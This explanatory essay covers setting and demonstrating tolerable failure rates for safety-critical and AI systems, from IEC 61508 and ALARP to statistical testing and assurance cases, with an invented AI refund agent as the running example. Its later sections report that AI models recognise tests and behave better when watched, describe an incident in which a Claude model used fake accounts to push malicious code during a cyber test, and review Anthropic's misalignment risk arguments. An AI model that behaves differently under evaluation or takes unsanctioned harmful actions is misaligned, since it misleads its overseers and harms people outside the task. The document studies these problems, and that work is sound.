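
Aviation regulators set a limit for each type of failure. Engineers in many other industries start from the danger a plant or machine would pose without protection and work out how much a safety system has to reduce it. They follow IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants. (Road vehicles have their own standards.) A safety function is a specific protective action, for example opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers assign each function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how much it has to reduce the risk.

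According to an official IEC overview (2022), safety integrity level (SIL) 1 covers risk reduction by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, SIL 2 up to 1,000, SIL 3 up to 10,000 and SIL 4 up to 100,000. In the overview's example, a machine without protection would kill one person about every ten years. A SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens this to about 800 years, but does not make the accident less severe.

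People often misquote the levels, even on official pages. A note beside the IEC's example wrongly puts the factor of 80 in SIL 2. *Control systems*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives one failure in a million demands as the best claim for a SIL 4 system that acts only occasionally, whereas the IEC's figures imply one in 100,000. For systems that act continuously, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead, and the lowest rate they can claim is 10⁻⁹.

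The refund agent makes ten times as many severe errors as the shop accepts, so it needs a risk reduction of 10, which is the bottom of the scale. Even that is a lot to expect of a person. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to act correctly one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. A typical operator would therefore bring the refund service exactly to its limit for severe failures. But HSE's figures are for people who respond when something calls for action, whereas the clerk has to find errors among thousands of ordinary refunds.

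A SIL also sets requirements for how engineers develop and maintain the system, because many dangerous failures have causes other than parts wearing out. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 44% were caused primarily by problems in the specification. More than 60% of the failures were built in before the system entered service, so a calculation based on how often components break would not have included them.

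IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk as the risk people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, but it doesn't determine how much risk that is. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, adds that authorities, companies or society may set the criteria, depending on the industry. Once someone has chosen a limit, the standard is useful for turning it into engineering requirements.

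### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires more than meeting a numerical target. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must reduce risks to employees and others "so far as reasonably practicable". Engineers usually speak of making risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE considers that the two phrases call for the same tests.

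The usual authority is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured a roof. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

If a measure has a net cost *C* and prevents harm worth *B*, the owner has to adopt it unless *C* > *kB*, where *k* is greater than 1. In an ordinary cost-benefit test, *k* would be 1. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the owner has to calculate *C* by subtracting any savings, such as less spending on replacing damaged plant, from the measure's cost.

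The judgment gives no value for *k*, and HSE says the courts have offered little guidance. SHP Online's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the case was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal one, and came 25 years before the Act. How strictly the test applies in a prosecution is therefore open to dispute. In practice, HSE also looks at recognised engineering standards. According to Ladkin (2008), it uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system has met the duty.

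### Three bases for a limit

These examples give three reasons for accepting a level of failure. The risk may be below a fixed level, it may compare well with that of the person or system that did the job before, or reducing it further may cost too much for the benefit. The same system may be acceptable for one of these reasons but not for another.

Take the refund agent with its independent checker, which leaves 19 minor failures and one severe failure a month. It just meets the shop's fixed limits. Now suppose that the staff who used to process refunds made 150 minor errors a month and one severe error every two months. The new service is much better than the staff on minor failures but twice as bad on severe ones, so the comparison has no clear winner. Finally, suppose that an additional check of names would cost £300 a month and prevent the remaining severe failure, which does £200 of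 harm. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the check. Under the ALARP test the shop would probably have to buy it, since £300 is hardly in gross disproportion to £200. (The 1974 Act is not about refunds, but the reasoning carries over.)

Fixed limits are the easiest to check, and they don't become looser when the previous system was bad. But the right number is hard to choose, because a limit can be too strict as well as too lenient. Avižienis and colleagues class an unjustifiably strict limit as a fault in the specification, because it raises costs and can make a project fail. Their example is the Advanced Automation System, a failed American air traffic control project that wasted $1.5 billion. Its original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, a hundred times as long.

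Comparing an agent with the existing system is practical because the alternative to an imperfect agent is usually an imperfect person. But the result depends on which person is used for the comparison. The refund agent might do better than an average clerk but worse than a careful one, or better than a clerk working alone but worse than a clerk with the same checker. Setting a limit by comparison also carries over the faults of the old system. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, though stated as an absolute number, was derived from the accident record of the 1960s. The FAA has kept it because aircraft have proved acceptably safe under it, not because anyone showed that the original record was good enough.

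The public also doesn't always accept a new technology that is only as safe as the old one. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that people seem to tolerate deaths from cars more than deaths from aviation or rail. They also report a judgement that the tolerable risk of death from autonomous vehicles is 100 times lower than from human drivers, though they give no source for the figure. These attitudes may be partly inconsistent, but people can have good reasons to demand more of a new system, such as uncertainty about how it will fail.

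Cost-benefit tests have the advantage of getting stricter as safeguards become cheaper. A shop that could not have afforded a checker five years ago may have no excuse for lacking one now. But someone has to put a price on the harm, and in the refund example the shop does this, even though it saves money if the price is low. The method is weakest for catastrophic failures, because their harm may be incommensurable with the benefits of correct service and therefore impossible to price.

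The shop would do best to combine the three. A fixed limit on severe failures protects customers even when protection is expensive, and the ALARP test requires further improvement once the shop has met that limit. The comparison with staff shows whether introducing the agent has made anything worse. Here, severe failures have doubled, which strengthens the case for the additional check of names.

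### Risks that fall on other people

The shop saves on staff by accepting one severe failure a month, but its customers bear the risk of losing their privacy. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the tolerability of risk as a social and political issue that requires an analysis of who bears the risk and who benefits.

Asking everyone at risk for consent is rarely possible. Unlike passengers, people who live under a flight path don't choose to have aircraft overhead, and giving each of them a veto would end aviation. Regulators instead protect such people through duties owed to them. The 1974 Act covers "others" as well as employees, and the FAA tells manufacturers to consider people outside the aircraft, such as ground crew. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led HSE to publish an account of how it decides which risks are tolerable. A public procedure like this gives people a chance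 to object to the reasoning before they are exposed to the risk, though it doesn't amount to individual consent.

A shop can reasonably accept the risk of small refund errors without a public inquiry if it finds and repays them, because it then bears most of the cost. It could also let customers choose to have a person handle their claim, so that using the agent is some evidence that they accept the risk. Neither remedy helps a customer whose address the agent discloses while handling someone else's request. That customer may never have claimed a refund or known that the agent existed. The shop has the least right to accept this risk on its own, so it should set the strictest limit on such disclosures, or prevent the agent from seeing other customers' records at all.

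Even if everyone accepts a limit on the average failure rate, the total number of failures can still be large. If the refund agent fails severely once in 10,000 requests, a shop that handles 10,000 requests a month will have one severe failure a month on average, and 10,000 such shops will have 10,000 between them. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI replicates them on a vast scale. The FAA partly guards against this by supplementing its numerical limit with a description of a catastrophic failure as one that nobody expects to happen in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a given type. The larger the fleet, the harder it is to meet that description. A supplier of refund agents could similarly set a limit on the total number of severe failures across all its customers.

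An average can also hide harm that falls on a few people. Suppose 100 of the shop's monthly requests come from customers who share a name with another customer, and the one severe failure always happens to one of them. The service meets the limit on average, but each of those 100 requests has a 1% chance of a severe failure, a hundred times the limit, while everyone else's risk is zero.

One solution is to apply the limit separately to each group that the shop can identify in advance for a good reason, such as shared names, and that is large enough for the shop to estimate its risk. Without these conditions, someone could always define a group narrowly enough to break any limit. For example, the customer who suffered this month's severe failure, considered alone, had a failure rate of 100%.

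New kinds of harm raise a similar problem. With the independent checker, the agent makes 1,572 fewer minor errors a year than the staff did, but six more severe ones. At £200 for each severe failure, the exchange is worth making if preventing a minor error is worth more than about 76p. A customer who regularly claims refunds might accept that exchange, because they get the benefit as well as the added risk. But for a customer whose address leaks during someone else's claim, the agent has only added a danger, and more accurate refunds for other people don't compensate for it.

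## What testing and operating experience can justify

The invented shop accepts a severe failure on no more than 0.01% of refund requests, or one in 10,000. The most direct way to check whether its refund service meets this limit is to run it on many requests and count the severe failures. Even if there are none, the true failure rate may be above zero, so the shop can conclude only that the rate is probably below some figure, which depends on how many requests it ran.

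### The 3/*n* rule

Suppose the service fails severely with probability *p* on each request, and that failures on different requests are independent. It then gets through *n* requests without a severe failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, such a run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would make the run less than 5% likely, so the largest value they keep satisfies

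(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* representative, independent trials without a failure, the shop can have 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. To bring that bound down to 0.01%, it needs 30,000 requests without a severe failure, which is three months of traffic.

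The 95% means that a service over the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that a service that has passed is within the limit. If the shop tested 100 services that were all just over the limit, about five would pass, and all five would still be over the limit.

The test also rejects many good services. With the attentive clerk, the refund service fails severely on 0.005% of requests, half the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of handling 30,000 requests without a severe failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a service would need a severe failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. If the shop decides in advance to allow one severe failure, it needs about 47,000 requests to have the same confidence that the service meets the limit.

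Minor failures are much easier to assess because they happen often enough to count. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, note that for a system that fails reasonably often, dividing failures by demands gives a practical estimate of the failure rate. If the unchecked agent has 190 minor failures in 10,000 requests in a month, the estimate is 1.9%, and the agent almost certainly breaks the 1% limit.

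The shop can sometimes save time by testing a safeguard separately. If it already knows that the agent makes severe errors on 0.1% of requests, it needs a checker that catches at least 90% of them. A checker below that standard has less than a 5% chance of catching 29 planted errors in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. Twenty-nine planted errors can therefore replace 30,000 requests, but only if they are as hard to spot as the agent's real errors. If the real ones involve customers who share a name and the planted ones don't, the test could greatly overstate the share of real errors the checker catches.

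### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a system that has run without failure is likely to continue doing so. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that the system survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). One way to represent complete ignorance about λ is to treat every value as equally likely. A system that has survived *t*₀ hours then survives another *t* hours with probability

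∫ e^(−λ(*t*₀ + *t*)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

where both integrals run over all values of λ from zero upwards. If *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and only a one in 11 chance of another ten thousand.

Failure-free operation cannot practically show that a system meets aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For even odds of running another billion hours without failure, the system must already have run for a billion hours without failure, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at around 115,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need more than a century. By the 3/*n* rule, 95% confidence that the system meets the limit would take three times as long.

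Littlewood and Strigini argue that better statistical methods cannot solve this problem, because there is too little evidence. An observer can make up for the missing evidence with beliefs held before the test, but these have to be very strong. In one of their examples, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand hours, so the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

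Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it achieves less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. When its estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time, testing had taken about 22 times that long. When the estimate reached 1,054 units, testing had taken 70 times the new estimate. In some large systems they mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

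Regulators have handled this differently. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western civil aviation authorities accept evidence of good software development practice without a statistical demonstration. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks that include statistical testing. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s never credited safety-critical software with failing less than once in 10,000 demands. The regulator could accept such a modest figure because each system was one of several layers of protection. The shop's limit for severe failures is the same, and a test of 30,000 demands is feasible.

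### What prior confidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proved parts of the software correct, or built it so simply that a thorough review would probably have found any mistake. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to combine this knowledge with test results. The method starts from the probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause the kind of failure in question.

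If the system has no relevant fault, it survives any number of trials. If it has one, let *x* be the chance that it nevertheless survives *n* trials. Its chance of surviving those *n* and 10*n* more is then *x*¹¹, because the whole run is 11 times as long. Allowing for both possibilities, the system survives the first *n* trials with probability *P* + (1 − *P*)*x*, and all 11*n* with probability *P* + (1 − *P*)*x*¹¹. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of 10*n* further successes after *n* successes. With *P* at 95%, this is

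(0.95 + 0.05*x*¹¹)/(0.95 + 0.05*x*)

*x* is unknown because it depends on how often a faulty system would fail. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore uses the value that gives the worst prediction.

| Chance that a faulty system survives *n* trials (*x*) | Chance of surviving 10*n* more after *n* successes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% |
| 0.78 | 96.4% |
| 0.9 | 97.1% |
| 1 | 100% |

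If *x* is close to zero, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so *n* successes show that this one has no relevant fault. If *x* is close to one, a faulty system fails so rarely that it will probably survive the next 10*n* trials. In the worst case, *x* lies between these extremes, and a faulty system fails rarely enough to pass the test but often enough to fail later. Even then, the system has about a 96% chance of surviving the next 10*n* trials. Strigini and Povyakalo also proved that assuming a mixture of possible failure rates for the faulty system cannot lower this figure.

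An observer who starts from ignorance would put the same chance at 9%, but nearly all of the difference comes from the prior. A system that is 95% likely to have no relevant fault already has at least a 95% chance of surviving any number of trials, and the *n* successes raise this lower bound by only about 1.4 percentage points.

Operating experience contributes more when the prediction covers a shorter period. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence people need to reach 95% confidence in future operation. They need 93% to predict ten times as much operation as they have seen, 82% to predict an equal amount, and 50% to predict a fifth as much.

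Using the worst case also protects against priors that only look cautious. Suppose an assessor gives a system a 50% chance of having no relevant fault and assumes that, if it has one, every failure probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Under this seemingly pessimistic prior, a faulty system would fail half the time on average and would hardly ever survive 1,000 trials. After 1,000 successes, the assessor would therefore be 99.9% confident of 10,000 more. With the same 50% chance of no fault, the worst-case prior gives only about 60% confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the general procedure of considering every prior that fits the available evidence, updating each one and reporting the lowest result.

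The 95% still needs a justification, and a developer's record could provide some of it. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all *n* past applications, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 95% therefore takes 18 successes out of 18, on products similar enough to the new one for the record to apply. Even then, as Strigini and Povyakalo point out, nobody can be certain that the earlier products had no faults.

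The remaining doubt can also dominate the estimate. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives an example in which a system has a 90% chance of having a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ and a 10% chance of having one of 10⁻². The average is about 10⁻³, ten thousand times higher than the figure the assessor considers most likely. Such doubt is reasonable even after expensive reviews. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

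A strong prior is especially hard to justify for learned systems, because nobody understands their inner workings in enough detail. Bishop and colleagues think nobody can realistically become substantially confident that a driverless car for ordinary roads has no relevant fault. The refund agent makes severe errors every month, so it clearly has relevant faults.

One could instead start from the belief that a learned system's failure rate is very low but not necessarily zero. Strigini and Povyakalo outline a version of the method for this. But the evidence for that belief would come largely from simulations, restricted trials and experience with similar systems, all of which raise the same questions about how well they represent actual use.

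The method works much better for a simple guard, such as the code that refuses any payment to a card other than the customer's. Suppose the shop is 95% sure that nothing in this code or the order records would let a misdirected payment through. If 30,000 requests then produce no misdirected payments, there is at least a 96% chance that the next 300,000 will produce none either. The shop would take two and a half years to receive that many requests.

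A single misdirected payment would destroy this confidence, because it would prove that a relevant fault exists. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, people normally withdraw it, find the cause and repair it. The argument then has to start again for the repaired version.

### Extending deployment in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular problem for developers of driverless cars. Only large-scale operation can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty makes large-scale operation hard to justify. A common response is to start with a few vehicles and add more as evidence accumulates.

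Bloomfield and Rushby describe how prior confidence allows a short period of testing to justify a longer period of operation. A type of aircraft may need to operate for a billion hours over its lifetime, but in its first year only a few aircraft will be flying, perhaps for 100,000 hours in total. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can support a prediction of safe operation for ten times as long, which is enough for that year. Safe operation in the first year then supports a prediction for the second, and so on.

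Bishop and colleagues worked out how quickly a fleet can grow on this basis. With 92% prior confidence, safe operation to date gives 95% confidence that about five times as much further operation will also be safe. After a safe year, the operator of a fixed-size fleet could therefore have that confidence in the next five years. But if the operator adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the total takes only √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so a safe year covers only about the next 17 months. The same arithmetic would apply to a supplier that sells its refund guard to a steadily increasing number of shops.

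Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman objects to extending deployment this way when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. Even then, early users carry more risk. Suppose the supplier of the refund guard accepts a 5% chance each year of a misdirected payment across all its customers, and has ten shops in the first year and 100 in the second. Each shop's share of the estimated risk is 0.5% in the first year and 0.05% in the second.

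Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethically sound, because the risk is tolerable from the start and experience reduces the estimate further. They compare it with the British requirement to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. The guard itself may not have changed, so the higher estimate for early users reflects what people didn't yet know about it.

This reply is convincing only if the prior itself is convincing. If the developers of a learned system have little evidence that the initial risk is tolerable, early users are helping to find out whether it is. These users should at least know this and be able to refuse, although people outside the system, such as other road users, usually cannot refuse.

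Staged deployment also needs a plan for failures, since even an acceptable system will eventually fail. A service at the limit of one severe failure in 10,000 requests has about a 10% chance of failing severely within 1,000 requests and a 50% chance within 7,000. An early failure may therefore be bad luck, or it may mean the service is much worse than its developers believed. The method of Bishop and colleagues cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because it relies on failure-free operation. They cite earlier work showing that the total number of accidents remains limited if developers remove faults after accidents and near misses. But they warn that a machine-learning system's failure rate may rise and fall without lasting improvement as developers try to repair it.

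### Assumptions that AI strains

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble future use. A system's operational profile is the mix and frequency of demands it meets in use, and a change in this profile can alter the failure rate even if the system stays the same. In the earlier variant of the refund example, all errors came from the hardest 10% of requests, where the agent failed 20% of the time. If the share of hard requests doubles after Christmas, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 4%.

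Learned systems are especially sensitive to such changes because they may fail on an input that looks much like others they handle correctly. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) therefore want developers to define precisely where a system will operate and, after training, draw random test cases from that setting. They reject fixed test sets for certification because information about the cases can leak into training and make the results look too good. For the shop, this means testing on a random sample of its own recent requests instead of a public benchmark for customer-service agents. An agent that does whatever its users ask is much harder to test this way because nobody can define its range of tasks in advance.

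The trials also need to be independent. Thirty thousand requests generated from the same few templates provide much less evidence than thirty thousand independent ones. How much this matters depends on what else the assessor knows. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conditions in which allowing for dependence barely changes the conclusion from failure-free tests. But according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), when the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence may eventually fall as successes accumulate, because a very long run of them can be a sign that the tests were too alike to reveal the system's faults.

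Someone or something also has to judge each trial correctly. If the judge notices only half of the severe failures, a clean record of *n* trials bounds the true rate at about 6/*n*, so the shop would need 60,000 requests. Missed failures are a particular concern when the judge is another language model, which may share the agent's blind spots.

Intervening to prevent a failure also makes a system harder to judge. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened, usually by simulation. They also found that when records count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, assessors can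 reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to be conservative.

Developers often change AI systems before accumulating much evidence about them. If the supplier introduced a new model in the fourth month, the shop's three-month test would provide little evidence about it. A repair can also introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that only another long run without failure could show that it hasn't.

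Evidence from an old version has some value if there is good reason to think the new one is at least as safe, but it may be less than people expect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which a driverless car completed 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessors had 80% confidence that the next version was at least as safe. They still needed another 69 million miles to establish the same strict safety claim for the new version.

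Finally, the calculations assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. Conventional software can violate this assumption if the test equipment differs from the real environment. AI models can also violate it if they detect that they are being tested. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an investigation into a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations. When researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models misbehaved less but more often said that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

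Other evidence suggests that this is a general problem. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, signs in the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model did, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

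Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its researchers deliberately test models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, but this figure does not show how often customers would see such behaviour with the usual safeguards.

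If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests may not help much. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of *n* tests and never fails on those. Only the other (1 − *r*)*n* tests provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). If it recognises 90% of the tests, 30,000 tests without a severe failure are equivalent to only 3,000, and the bound on severe failures rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the results can't set a bound on failures when it doesn't suspect a test, however many tests are run.

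The shop can reduce this problem by using records of real requests, as long as it checks for failures in a way the agent cannot detect, such as comparing payments with orders at the end of the month. Gathering those records exposes customers to the agent's mistakes, so the shop should start by giving the agent a small share of its requests and use the guard on payments from the first day.

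## Assurance arguments and formal rules for justified reliance

Suppose the invented refund service handles 30,000 requests without a severe failure. This supports the shop's claim about the service only if the requests resembled future ones, the agent has not changed since, and whoever checked the results would have noticed a failure. The count doesn't show that these conditions hold, so engineers set out the reasons to believe them in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system has a stated property in a stated setting.

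### From evidence to a claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, trace assurance arguments to the "structured safety case" of the 1970s, in which developers had to explain how a system's design, checks and tests combined to make it safe. In the 1990s engineers began to arrange the explanation as a tree. The top claim states the property and the use it applies to. Subclaims support the top claim and may have subclaims of their own, and each branch ends in evidence, such as test results or a code review.

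The shop's top claim might be that the refund service, with its current agent, guard and staff, fails severely on no more than 0.01% of this shop's requests. The shop could support this claim with two subclaims: that payments go to the wrong person on no more than 0.006% of requests, and that the agent discloses personal data on no more than 0.004%. As evidence for the first, the shop could review the guard's code and audit the order records that the guard relies on. For the second, it could search a sample of the agent's messages for names and addresses that belong to someone else. If the shop later lets the agent change delivery addresses, the case will no longer cover what the agent does.

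Both subclaims could be true and the top claim still false, because the agent might fail severely in a third way, such as closing a customer's account. The shop therefore has to add a claim that it has found every kind of severe failure. The top claim then follows by addition.

### Deductive steps and defeaters

In practice, the steps of an assurance argument are often inductive, meaning that the subclaims strongly support the claim above them but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In a deductive step, the claim above must be true if the subclaims are. Making a step deductive usually requires an extra claim, like the one about every kind of severe failure. They call this a side condition, and it needs its own evidence. A vague doubt about the argument then becomes a doubt about one particular claim,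 which somebody can investigate. Early in a project, when much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, developers can add a placeholder claim that something is missing and leave it visibly unsupported.

Deduction doesn't make uncertain evidence certain. At the bottom of the tree, people still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough to accept a claim, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that they often ask the wrong question. It isn't enough that the claim is probable given the evidence. The evidence must also discriminate between the claim and its negation. One measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true and if it were false:

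(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)) ÷ (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

For example, suppose the shop uses a program to compare payments with orders each month. Last year the program caught every error that the shop planted. The shop has since begun to pay some refunds in store credit, and it wants to claim that the program checks those correctly. Last year's result was just as likely whether or not the program can handle store credit, so the measure is zero. A manager who was already 90% sure of the program will still be 90% sure after reading the old results, and may mistake them for strong support. If the shop instead plants errors in store-credit refunds, and the program has a 90% chance of catching them all if it handles store credit properly and a 10% chance if it doesn't,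 a result with every error caught has a measure of 0.8.

Bloomfield and Rushby call anything that would break the argument a defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support its claim well enough, as with last year's planted errors. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer's complaint that someone else's address appeared in a message. Developers who find either kind must show that it isn't a real problem, or change the system or the argument.

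Their standard for a finished case is indefeasibility, a concept taken from the theory of knowledge. The people who make the case must be sure that they have dealt with every doubt they identified, and that no new information they could reasonably foresee would change the conclusion. Some doubts may remain, as long as they have examined and accepted them. The shop might accept that about one order record in a million lists the wrong card. But if nobody has asked whether staff can edit the card on an order, the case isn't indefeasible, even if it turns out that they can't.

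Taken literally, the standard of indefeasibility is impossible to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby write that indefeasibility is lost when there may be doubts that nobody knows about, and such doubts are always possible. A workable version is that the search for doubts should be systematic and other people should be able to inspect its results, much as engineers keep a log of the hazards they have looked for.

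### Bias, numbers and paperwork

Critics of assurance cases worry most about confirmation bias, because the people who write a case are trying to show that the system is good. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that outside reviewers are a good defence but say they tend to arrive late and only occasionally. Their own remedies can be used at every step. Developers can ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, and they can write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. A countercase should catch honest oversights, but it will help less with a developer who would lose money if it succeeded, so the shop would be wise to have someone other than the agent's supplier write it.

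Another objection is that people who write assurance cases rarely state how confident anyone should be in them. Suppose a case rests on ten claims and each has a 5% chance of being false. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is only about 60%, and if they are not, it could be as low as 50%. Accepting each claim once its evidence crosses some threshold can hide how these doubts add up. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer judgements such as low, medium and high to numbers, though they think it useful to test how a range of probabilities changes the result. That is sensible where the numbers would be guesses. But the shop will need a number if it wants to combine its case with test results, because the conservative statistical methods require a prior probability that the system has no relevant fault, and the assurance case is the obvious place to get one.

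An assurance case can also become paperwork that nobody uses. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many engineers see assurance as extra work done after the real work, and that fear of missing something produces long cases with evidence added "just in case". They want developers to start the case alongside the design, when a gap in the argument can still change what they build. A stricter method could produce even longer documents. One practical test is to check the record of defeaters. If a year of searching for them has changed neither the refund service nor the argument, either the service was unusually good from the start or the search was a formality.

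### A safety case for AI models

AI companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind about their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assesses the risk that Anthropic's models might act autonomously against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and puts it at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by the evaluation group METR.

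Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a longer argument about misalignment, which is the problem of models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. It has eight main claims. In brief:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities for acting covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
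4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the known and the context-dependent kinds.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the unnoticed, pervasive kind.
7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately engineered misalignment into a model is low.

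Claim 7 is a side condition in the sense of Assurance 2.0. Without it, the other claims could all be true and a catastrophe could still happen in a way nobody had considered.

Claim 3 shows how hard it is to make such an argument deductive. Its four subclaims each draw on a different source: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained the present models, and its tests of their alignment. Individually they make hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to make it very unlikely. This works if the sources are reasonably independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of hidden misalignment is initially 20%, and that the evidence from each source is five times as likely if the model is aligned as if it isn't. Four independent sources reduce the chance to 0.04%. If all four would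 mislead for the same reason, they provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is nearly 5%.

A possible shared reason is that the model can recognise tests, which would make its good behaviour in them weak evidence. If earlier models could also recognise tests, what Anthropic learned from them would be less reliable too. This is an undercutting defeater, and METR (2026) had made it the main point of disagreement in a March review of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Stating this doubt is better than omitting it, but indefeasibility also requires a reason to think that the doubt wouldn't change the conclusion.

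Anthropic also included Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is about the Claude family of models. Such a review may well find mistakes, but Claude's approval carries little weight because a model hiding its misalignment would presumably approve too.

### A true conclusion with a weak argument

In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

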